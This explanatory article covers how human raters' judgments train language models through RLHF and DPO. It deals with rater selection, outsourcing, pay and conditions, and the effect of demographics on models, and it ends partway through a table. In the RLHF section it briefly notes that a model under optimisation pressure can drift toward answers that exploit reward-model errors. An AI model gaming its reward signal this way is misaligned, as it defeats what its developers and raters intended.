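# Human raters and contractors as unacknowledged co-authors of an AI's intended behavior

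## How human ratings become an AI's training target

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of existing writing. This makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but does little to make it answer questions usefully, politely or truthfully. To get that behavior, developers pay people to judge the model's answers and then train the model on the judgments. These people are called raters (or annotators, labelers or crowdworkers in research papers), and most of them are contractors who work through outside firms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that made their judgments central. The developer describes in general terms what it wants from the model, and raters decide, many thousands of times, which answers fit that description.

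*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A rater compared two answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

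This was an easy choice, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the record contains only the choice, not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer had the right name, but it was also longer than the other, was written in full sentences, and included a warning about its own reliability. Any of these differences could have swayed the rater, and a single comparison can't show which did. Thousands of comparisons resolve much of this ambiguity, but not necessarily all of it.

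### From a choice to a score

RLHF usually has three stages, and raters work in the first two. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they write answers. Given the South African question, a rater would type out a good reply, and the developer would train the model to imitate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. Raters wrote answers to 12,725 prompts and had also written 11,295 of those prompts, though the second figure somewhat overstates their output because the researchers built several training examples out of a single instruction.

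Writing good answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer to write. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so in the second stage raters compare answers. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The rating interface encouraged ties where two responses seemed about equally good, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training, so those judgments had no direct effect on the result.

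The comparisons (the preference data) go into a second model, the reward model. This is a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that instead of a next word it outputs one number, a score for the response it has just processed. Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. For each pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

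loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r(preferred) is the score of the response the rater chose, and r(rejected) is the score of the other response to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

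| Score gap, preferred minus rejected | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose 100 raters had seen the South African pair and 73 had chosen GPT-4's answer. A gap of 3 would produce little loss for those 73, but a loss of about 3.05 for each of the other 27, for an average of 0.86 over all 100. The average is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.58 at a gap of 1. It is lowest where σ(gap) equals 0.73, which is a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, so a 73% preference corresponds to a lead of about one point. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, and adding ten to every score would change no prediction. The researchers therefore had to set the zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the scale so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

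The example uses a hundred raters for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, to save money. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists merging several raters' judgments as a separate step between collecting the rankings and training the reward model, and gives majority rule as one way to do it. For most of InstructGPT's data, that step had nothing to merge. Training the reward model merged the raters' judgments instead, because one set of scores had to fit the choices of about forty people, who had judged mostly different examples.

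In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving aside a term that mixes in some of the original training text, to limit losses on other tasks, training maximizes the average of

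r(answer) − β log( π_new(answer) / π_start(answer) )

where π_new(answer) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_start(answer) is the probability that it gave after the first stage, and β sets how much any departure costs. OpenAI used a β of 0.02. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift toward answers that exploit its errors. No rater judges anything at this stage. InstructGPT went through about 256,000 rounds of answer and score, on some 31,000 customer prompts, and whatever the comparisons had captured of the raters' views reached the language model as one number per answer.

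Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the objective above has an exact solution, in which a response's score equals β log( π_new / π_start ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the pairwise loss:

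loss = −log σ( β log[ π_new(preferred) / π_start(preferred) ] − β log[ π_new(rejected) / π_start(rejected) ] )

Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning. Raters do the same job as before, because the method needs the same pairs. It also makes the same assumption about how scores relate to choices, so most questions about whose judgment the data reflect apply equally here.

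RLHF is no longer the whole of this phase of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one component alongside newer methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Paid comparison continues, however. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic said this phase aims to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave. On the same page, Anthropic reported that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It did not say there how many workers it engages or how much of the training signal comes from them.

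### Measures of agreement

If all raters made the same choices, it would matter little which ones a developer hired. Researchers therefore measure how much raters agree, commonly in three ways.

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to misread because two raters who pick at random will also agree some of the time. If each item has two responses and each rater picks the left-hand one about half the time, they will agree on about 50% of items by chance alone.

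Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If raters agree 73% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

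Chance agreement can vary a lot depending on how often each rater uses each answer. If two raters check responses for harmful content and each flags 10% of them, by chance they would both pass 81% and both flag 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, slightly lower than in the first case despite a much higher agreement rate. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates.

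Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 73% case, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.50, again 0.46, apart from a small correction for sample size. It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and can count a near miss on a seven-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. This is useful for preference datasets, which often have several raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

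None of these measures shows who is right. Two raters can agree because both read the guidelines as the developer meant them, because they share a background, or because the developer hired only people who already agreed with it.

### InstructGPT and "Who are we aligning to?"

The last of those possibilities was partly true of InstructGPT. OpenAI made it the default language model for its paying developers in January 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and the InstructGPT paper is still unusually detailed about the people involved. Its figures are dated, because models and labeling operations have changed a great deal since, but they let a reader follow a single project from the hiring of raters to the finished model.

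Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive content in prompts and responses, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
- They ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
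- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups between them, and could not legally hire on demographic grounds.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking tasks, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because the fourth part had no objective score, they made the final selection by judgment.

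A test like this makes sense because the project needed people who would notice harmful content and take the task seriously, and a developer can hardly check for that except against its own examples. But the test also filtered raters by their preferences before they recorded any comparisons. Someone with careful and consistent views about what makes an answer good was less likely to get the job if those views differed from the researchers'. Since the cutoff was soft and well short of 100%, the test narrowed the range of opinion among raters but came nowhere near eliminating disagreement.

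OpenAI also sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them replied. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten held at least an undergraduate degree. Filipino and Bangladeshi respondents made up 22% each and Americans 17%. All 19 agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair, and the rest were neutral. The survey is limited because it covers few people, perhaps half the team, and they were on contract to OpenAI when they answered. Still, these raters felt that they understood the task, yet any two of them chose differently on roughly a quarter of comparisons, which suggests that people can find the same instructions clear and still read them differently.

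In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", which the conference version moved to an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues named the particular people whose preferences had shaped the model. They did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. They first named the raters, who produced the demonstrations and comparisons, and whose choices reflected their instructions, the fact that they were being paid, and who was paying them. They then named themselves, and by proxy OpenAI, because they had written the instructions, which changed during the project, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also named OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the raters judged. Raters could not see where a prompt came from or what its author would do with the answer, so they had to guess what the author wanted from a line or two of text.

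The researchers added that these customers were not representative of the people whom language models affect, or even of all users. For most of the project, OpenAI had admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The researchers also declined to argue that raters, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences. Their stated goal was to show that the technique could align a model with one specific group for one specific use.

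Two experiments help show how much the results depended on that particular group of raters. The researchers hired more raters, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Those models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The reward model had therefore learned something more general than the habits of particular individuals, but how much more general is hard to say, since the new raters came from the same two vendors and the five groups had all passed the same test. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the release, OpenAI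 conceded that the model's fit with broader groups needed more work. It also wrote that aligning to the average rater's preference may be undesirable in many cases, for instance where a text disproportionately affects a minority.

Ouyang and colleagues thanked about 40 of the raters by name in the paper's acknowledgments and wrote that the work would have been impossible without them, but did not list them among the twenty authors.

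### Three candidate answers

When a model trained this way behaves as intended, it is not obvious whose intention that is. One answer is that it is the developer's. OpenAI picked raters who tended to agree with its researchers, wrote their instructions, settled their questions, and decided which judgments to use and which to throw away, as it did with ties. On this view, a rater is something like a clerk who applies a policy to more cases than the people who wrote it have time for. Coyne distinguishes this role from two others, a source of evidence and a person with some authority of their own over the result.

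The case for treating raters as co-authors begins with the decisions their instructions left to them. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what each user wanted, and to weigh truthfulness and possible harm using the guidelines and their own best judgment. The researchers could have reviewed only a fraction of the resulting comparisons. When the guidelines don't cover a case, the rater's choice is the only specification the model gets for it, and another rater might well have chosen differently.

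It is also possible that nobody intended a behavior and that it came from merging many raters' choices. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, saying that there was no one answer and offering several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. Raters may then have tended to favor answers that hedged, and the reward model would have picked up the pattern. If they were right, the researchers gave a reasonable instruction and each rater may have applied it reasonably, but the combined choices produced a trait that the researchers listed among the model's mistakes. More generally, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses an analogy between this kind of training and an election to prove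 that training on preferences alone can give a significantly worse model than the best one available, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Elections have long been known to yield outcomes that few voters wanted, and a reward model also has to combine many people's choices into one result.

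## Who the raters are and how labeling is outsourced

The InstructGPT researchers could thank their raters by name because there were only about forty of them. Labeling has since become an industry in which developers buy ratings from vendors, some vendors hire through staffing agencies, and a single project can involve thousands of people. No public data give the size of the whole workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy organization TechEquity, estimates that it is probably in the tens of thousands, based on the size of the contracting firms that operate in the United States.

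### Project Lily

Leaked documents give the most detailed recent view of this work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some real prompts, and spoke to someone who works with them.

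A rater picks a task from a dashboard and receives a prompt that a real user typed, sometimes with the whole conversation. The rater writes a summary of what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses. Among other things, the ratings are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as a person.

InstructGPT's raters also had to work out what users wanted, but Project Lily's raters write down their answer before they rate anything. This probably makes their work easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether a low score came from a bad response or from an odd reading of the prompt. The written answers also show how much the raters contribute. Suppose a user writes that a landlord is keeping the deposit and asks what to do. One rater might summarize this as a request for a letter to the landlord, and another as a question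 about tenants' rights. The same response could then deserve a high score from the first rater and a low one from the second. OpenAI's guide calls for responses that reflect an understanding of the user's intent, but the user isn't there to confirm it, so the raters score responses against their own reading of it.

Raters don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and may mention where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. On its page about the filter, OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too much or too little when context is limited. Under the guide, raters should escalate any task that contains personal information or raises a safety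 concern.

Users may not know that the raters exist. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI did not answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

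*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) relays accounts of similar work from contractors, hired through Outlier and other vendors, who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. Several said they could see details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and two had seen selfies. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see but lets them see some on personalization projects.

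### Who hires, checks and dismisses

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days after the first story, draws on further documents and on interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a vendor that recruits raters, sets the terms of their contracts and removes those who break the rules. Other contractors, called reviewers, do much of the checking of raters' work. A rater on such a project can therefore work, be corrected and be dismissed without dealing with anyone at OpenAI.

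Google has outsourced some of its rating through an extra layer of subcontractors. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies raters who work on Gemini and other products. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, counted about 1,400 of them in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, joined in 2023 after a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him on LinkedIn. He was among the first 25 "super raters", most of whom have a master's degree or doctorate. GlobalLogic was soon hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing agencies when that was not enough. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, citing confidential union records, count at least seven such subcontractors. The Christian Science Monitor reported on some 90 outside recruiting firms, many of them competing for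 GlobalLogic's contracts. Fraizer reports that people hired through agencies earned about two thirds as much as their coworkers after the agency took its cut.

When the union filed a federal complaint about conditions at GlobalLogic, Google responded that the raters were employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet, and that Hitachi was responsible for their employment conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that Google also said it chooses its suppliers carefully and audits them against a code of conduct. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* quotes a similar statement after layoffs later that year. The legal question is unsettled. The National Labor Relations Board had ruled that Alphabet controlled two other groups of contract workers closely enough to count as their employer, and Alphabet contested the rulings in court. Google's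 position is about who owes the raters wages and bargaining rights, and it doesn't address who decides what a good answer is.

The distance between developer and rater can still affect the ratings by limiting whom raters can ask about hard cases. InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. At GlobalLogic, Levario and other union members used the company's internal channels in January 2025 to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned use of the social channels during working hours, and it dismissed Levario soon afterwards. The union alleges that the company fired him for raising the issue of pay. Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic had forbidden content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while expecting them to maintain 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article. Raters who can't discuss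 unclear cases have to settle them alone, which makes the developer less likely to learn where its guidelines are unclear.

### Raters who use AI to produce ratings

The second 404 Media story was about raters who used chatbots to do their work. All three contractors said the rules forbid this, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit raters from using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

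Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. One document bars reviewers from using detection tools such as GPTZero, because it considers them unreliable, and from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, a certain style of punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to tell raters what aroused suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

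No one has published a figure for how common the practice is. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another said that when people post an example in Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. These are impressions, and the Slack examples had already made someone suspicious. Even a full count of dismissals would miss raters who weren't caught and include any whom reviewers had wrongly accused.

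When a rater uses a chatbot to produce a rating, it looks like any other rating in the preference data, which makes it hard to tell whose intent the model learns. The developer has paid for a person's judgment but received the chatbot's, and that chatbot may be an earlier version of the model in training. Developers also use AI feedback on purpose, but then they choose the model and write its instructions.

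Andrew Lauzon, a union member who worked on Google's AI models as a super rater at GlobalLogic, described the opposite policy in an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote. He said that managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini and move on, instead of spending an hour on their own research. If his account is right, an error in a Gemini response could have survived because Gemini repeated it when the rater checked.

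Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. The scoring formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose careful raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.99 points. If one rater in five chooses at random, the share falls to 68.4% and the lead to 0.77. If one in five instead picks the response they think is worse, the share falls to 63.8% and the lead to 0.57. The contractor was partly right, since the better response still comes out ahead, but the model learns a weaker preference for it. This assumes there are many other ratings of similar responses. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so there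 were no other ratings of the same pair to offset a careless choice.

Working conditions could lead many raters to make mistakes in the same direction, and those mistakes do not cancel out the way random choices tend to.

### Time limits, unclear standards and missing expertise

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with grievances had more reason to respond, and the respondents include content writers and internet safety evaluators as well as people who rate chatbots, so the percentages aren't representative of the industry. But the respondents worked for 28 vendors, so a single badly run firm can't explain the results.

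Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing. A worker at Telus, another vendor, said the company paid only for the allotted minutes. Two Telus workers reported a rate of $14 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute task pays about $1.17, and a rater who takes ten minutes to do it earns $7 an hour.

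Under those terms it makes sense for raters to judge by whatever is quickest to see, such as length, layout or a confident tone, because nobody pays them for the time it takes to check a fact. This does no harm when the fuller answer is also the right one, as in the comparison about South Africa's president. When the fuller answer is wrong, a reward model trained mostly on hurried ratings could learn to favor polish over accuracy, even though no rater believes polish matters more. The survey didn't examine any labels, so how often this happens is unknown. Time limits may also affect which comparisons end up in the data. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally escalate or skip tasks because the time is too short, and the tasks they skip are presumably the longer and harder ones.

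Respondents were also unsure how their employers judged them. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Vendors often use automated systems that flag and suspend workers who miss their targets. Thirty-one percent of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Some said that reviewers rejected their work without giving a reason. A former Outlier worker who specialized in business recalled a non-specialist marking down their answers on projects that the company tended to call objective but that the worker described as subjective.

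A rater in this position has good reason to give the answer the reviewer probably expects. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters of AI responses had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that didn't cover the range of responses they saw. It is not clear how GlobalLogic calculated accuracy, and 97% may be reasonable for a factual check or a formatting rule. But even InstructGPT's screened raters disagreed with one another on about a quarter of comparisons. If accuracy on comparisons like those means matching a reviewer's choice, most raters could reach 97% only by learning the reviewer's preferences instead of reporting their own. The data would then show high agreement, which a developer could easily mistake for quality, but the preferences in it would be those of a reviewer who may also be a contractor and may also be guessing.

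Vendors do need some check of this kind to catch people like the rater who picked responses at random. A milder check would dismiss people for careless work but not for a defensible minority opinion. Reviewers would then have to read the reasons behind a rating, which takes longer than comparing two answers.

The third complaint is training, which 36% of respondents called ineffective, 49% moderately effective and 15% highly effective. In their summary, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this figure appears to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". In the detailed breakdown, 46% said this happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said at least once a month.

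Guidelines can require raters to judge answers outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GlobalLogic's raters had been told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google reportedly told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood, and add a note that they didn't know the field. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is partly a fair answer, since someone who knows no medicine can still tell whether a medical answer is readable. But if the rater has to include that judgment in an overall score and the note doesn't stay attached, whoever uses the score can't tell a guess about the medicine from a doctor's opinion.

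Google also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work. If so, these ratings are used more for testing than for training, and they influence Gemini through what Google decides to fix or release. Some of the raters' other work was closer to ordinary authorship. According to Fraizer, Levario often rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* also describes super raters rewriting Gemini's responses.

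### From crowdworkers to specialists

The super raters were an early sign of a wider change in who does this work. As models improved, careful general readers could spot fewer of their mistakes, and developers began to pay for professional knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruiting programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta.

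| Group | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan contractors who identified violent and abusive content for OpenAI | Under $2 | Fraizer, citing a 2023 investigation by Time |
| US data workers in the 2025 survey | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic generalist raters, 2025 | From $16 | Fraizer |
| GlobalLogic super raters, 2025 | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Specialists hired through vendors, 2026 | Up to $150 and beyond | Bianet |

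These figures are not strictly comparable. The last row gives the top of a range, which is a poor guide to what a typical specialist earns. Hourly rates also leave out unpaid waiting. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

Specialists have not replaced cheaper labor elsewhere either. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, cites 2024 reports that Kenyan workers who train AI models earned very low wages and that a crowdwork platform used by Google made its workers waive their right to collective legal action.

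Hiring specialists makes it harder to think of raters as clerks who apply a developer's policy. OpenAI's researchers could screen InstructGPT's raters because the researchers could judge most of the prompts themselves. A developer that hires a tax lawyer to judge tax advice usually can't screen the lawyer this way without another tax lawyer. In its statement to Cox, Mercor described its workers as hired for their "expertise and judgement". Some specialists also write the rubrics that graders apply, which extends one person's judgment to many more responses.

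Vendors don't always use the expertise they recruit. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. The jobs are also insecure. Gulf News cites internal documents that reportedly show GlobalLogic developing automation for tasks its human raters do.

### What developers disclose about raters

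"Unacknowledged" is too strong a word for some raters. The InstructGPT paper named its raters, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a paragraph on crowd workers. In it, the company commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation and follow its wellness standards for these workers. Like the card for Claude Opus 5, this card omits the number of workers and their countries, pay and instructions.

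A year earlier, the Claude 4 system card had listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of the model's training data. The newer card lists material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The change may only be a rewording, since "private datasets" could include what contractors produce, but the new list no longer shows that people were paid to make any of the data.

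The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave Anthropic no points on three disclosures: its main sources of human-generated data, the instructions it gives them, and raters' pay, location and protections. On sources, Anthropic said that it uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It had published instructions for raters in earlier research, but the assessors couldn't tell whether it still used them. It had also published a good deal about raters' protections, but to earn the third point it would also have had to state their pay and name any country that is home to at least a quarter of them.

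For other developers, the available numbers mostly come from outside the companies. The figure of ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI projects comes from a leaked document. Google's total is not public, but Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that it may be as high as 12,000 across seven to ten contracting firms. The union has an interest in a high estimate, but Google could correct it.

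Raters are seldom free to discuss their work publicly. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. A worker at Digitive, one of the firms that supply staff to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that nondisclosure agreements kept them from describing the job in any detail, even on a résumé.

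## Whether a rater's background changes the ratings and the model

Developers seldom disclose where their raters live, let alone anything else about them. Whether this omission matters depends on whether people from different backgrounds rate the same responses differently, and whether a model trained on one group's ratings behaves differently from a model trained on another's. These questions are easy to confuse, but evidence about ratings doesn't settle the question about models. Training combines thousands of judgments, so a difference between groups could disappear or be too small to notice in the model's answers.

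### Testing both claims on the same data

Most research on raters' backgrounds has examined only the ratings, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained models on the ratings they collected for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform that finds participants for research. Each participant read five prompts, each with a chatbot's response, and said on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

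All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers, including a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. This gave the raters plenty to disagree about. They all drew from the same pool, so differences between groups can't be due to the groups having discussed different things.

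Ali and colleagues then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. These are the effects that reached statistical significance:

| Raters compared | Judgment | Odds ratio | If 40% of the second group agree, the first group's share is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
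| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black with White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Black with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Aged 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The paper describes the first row as men rating responses 18% less toxic, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. An odds ratio of 0.82 means a man's odds of agreeing are 18% lower than a woman's. The last column shows what that might look like in practice.

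Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and politics, ethnicity and age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Of the 70 effects the researchers estimated, seven were significant, while three or four would be expected by chance alone. The effects of gender, ethnicity and age are mostly too strong to be due to chance, but those of political orientation are less certain.

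Raters from the same group also disagreed considerably with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. If being a woman largely determined what a person found toxic, women would agree with one another far more.

To test whether these differences affected models, the researchers used direct preference optimization on seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on one group's ratings and another on an equal number from the contrasting group. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings did so 4.7 points more often than models trained on Black raters'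 ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, than models trained on men's. These effects were consistent across the seven models, and none extended significantly to the other quality. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

So both claims held in this experiment, with modest effects. Black and conservative raters gave the responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. A difference in strictness alone would not explain this, because direct preference optimization learns only from which of two responses did better, and a group that marked everything half a point higher would produce the same comparisons. Unless the difference arose when the researchers turned ratings into pairs, the groups must also have disagreed about which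 responses were better.

GPT-4o-mini graded the finished models, and two human experts who checked 50 of the responses agreed with it 85% of the time. But any grader of emotional awareness needs a standard, which may be closer to one group's than another's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models as judges of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, and found that their judgments best matched those of White and college-educated raters. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the 23, but if its judgments also match White raters' best, it would tend to favor models trained on their preferences, and Black graders might have reversed the ranking. The experiment is good evidence that the models differed, but weaker evidence that one was more emotionally aware.

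Other features of the study also limit how widely its result applies. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five responses, so the comparison by ethnicity uses at most 690 ratings per group. The models are small by commercial standards, and most are "uncensored" versions, whose behavior may be easier to change. Raters' gender probably matters more for prompts about women than for prompts about spreadsheets. The participants also weren't working raters. They saw short definitions of the five qualities, but nobody screened them for agreement with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or marked them down for unexpected answers. Either practice would probably shrink the differences between groups.

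### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Each response had about three raters, and they disagreed a lot, so Ali and colleagues also had to decide how to handle conflicting ratings. They tried five methods on the toxicity ratings and compared each resulting model with the same model before training.

| Method | Labels used | Change in toxicity (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per response | −0.242 |
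| Average the ratings and round | One per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | One per response | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's label | One per response | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | One each, for roughly 15% of responses | −0.039 |

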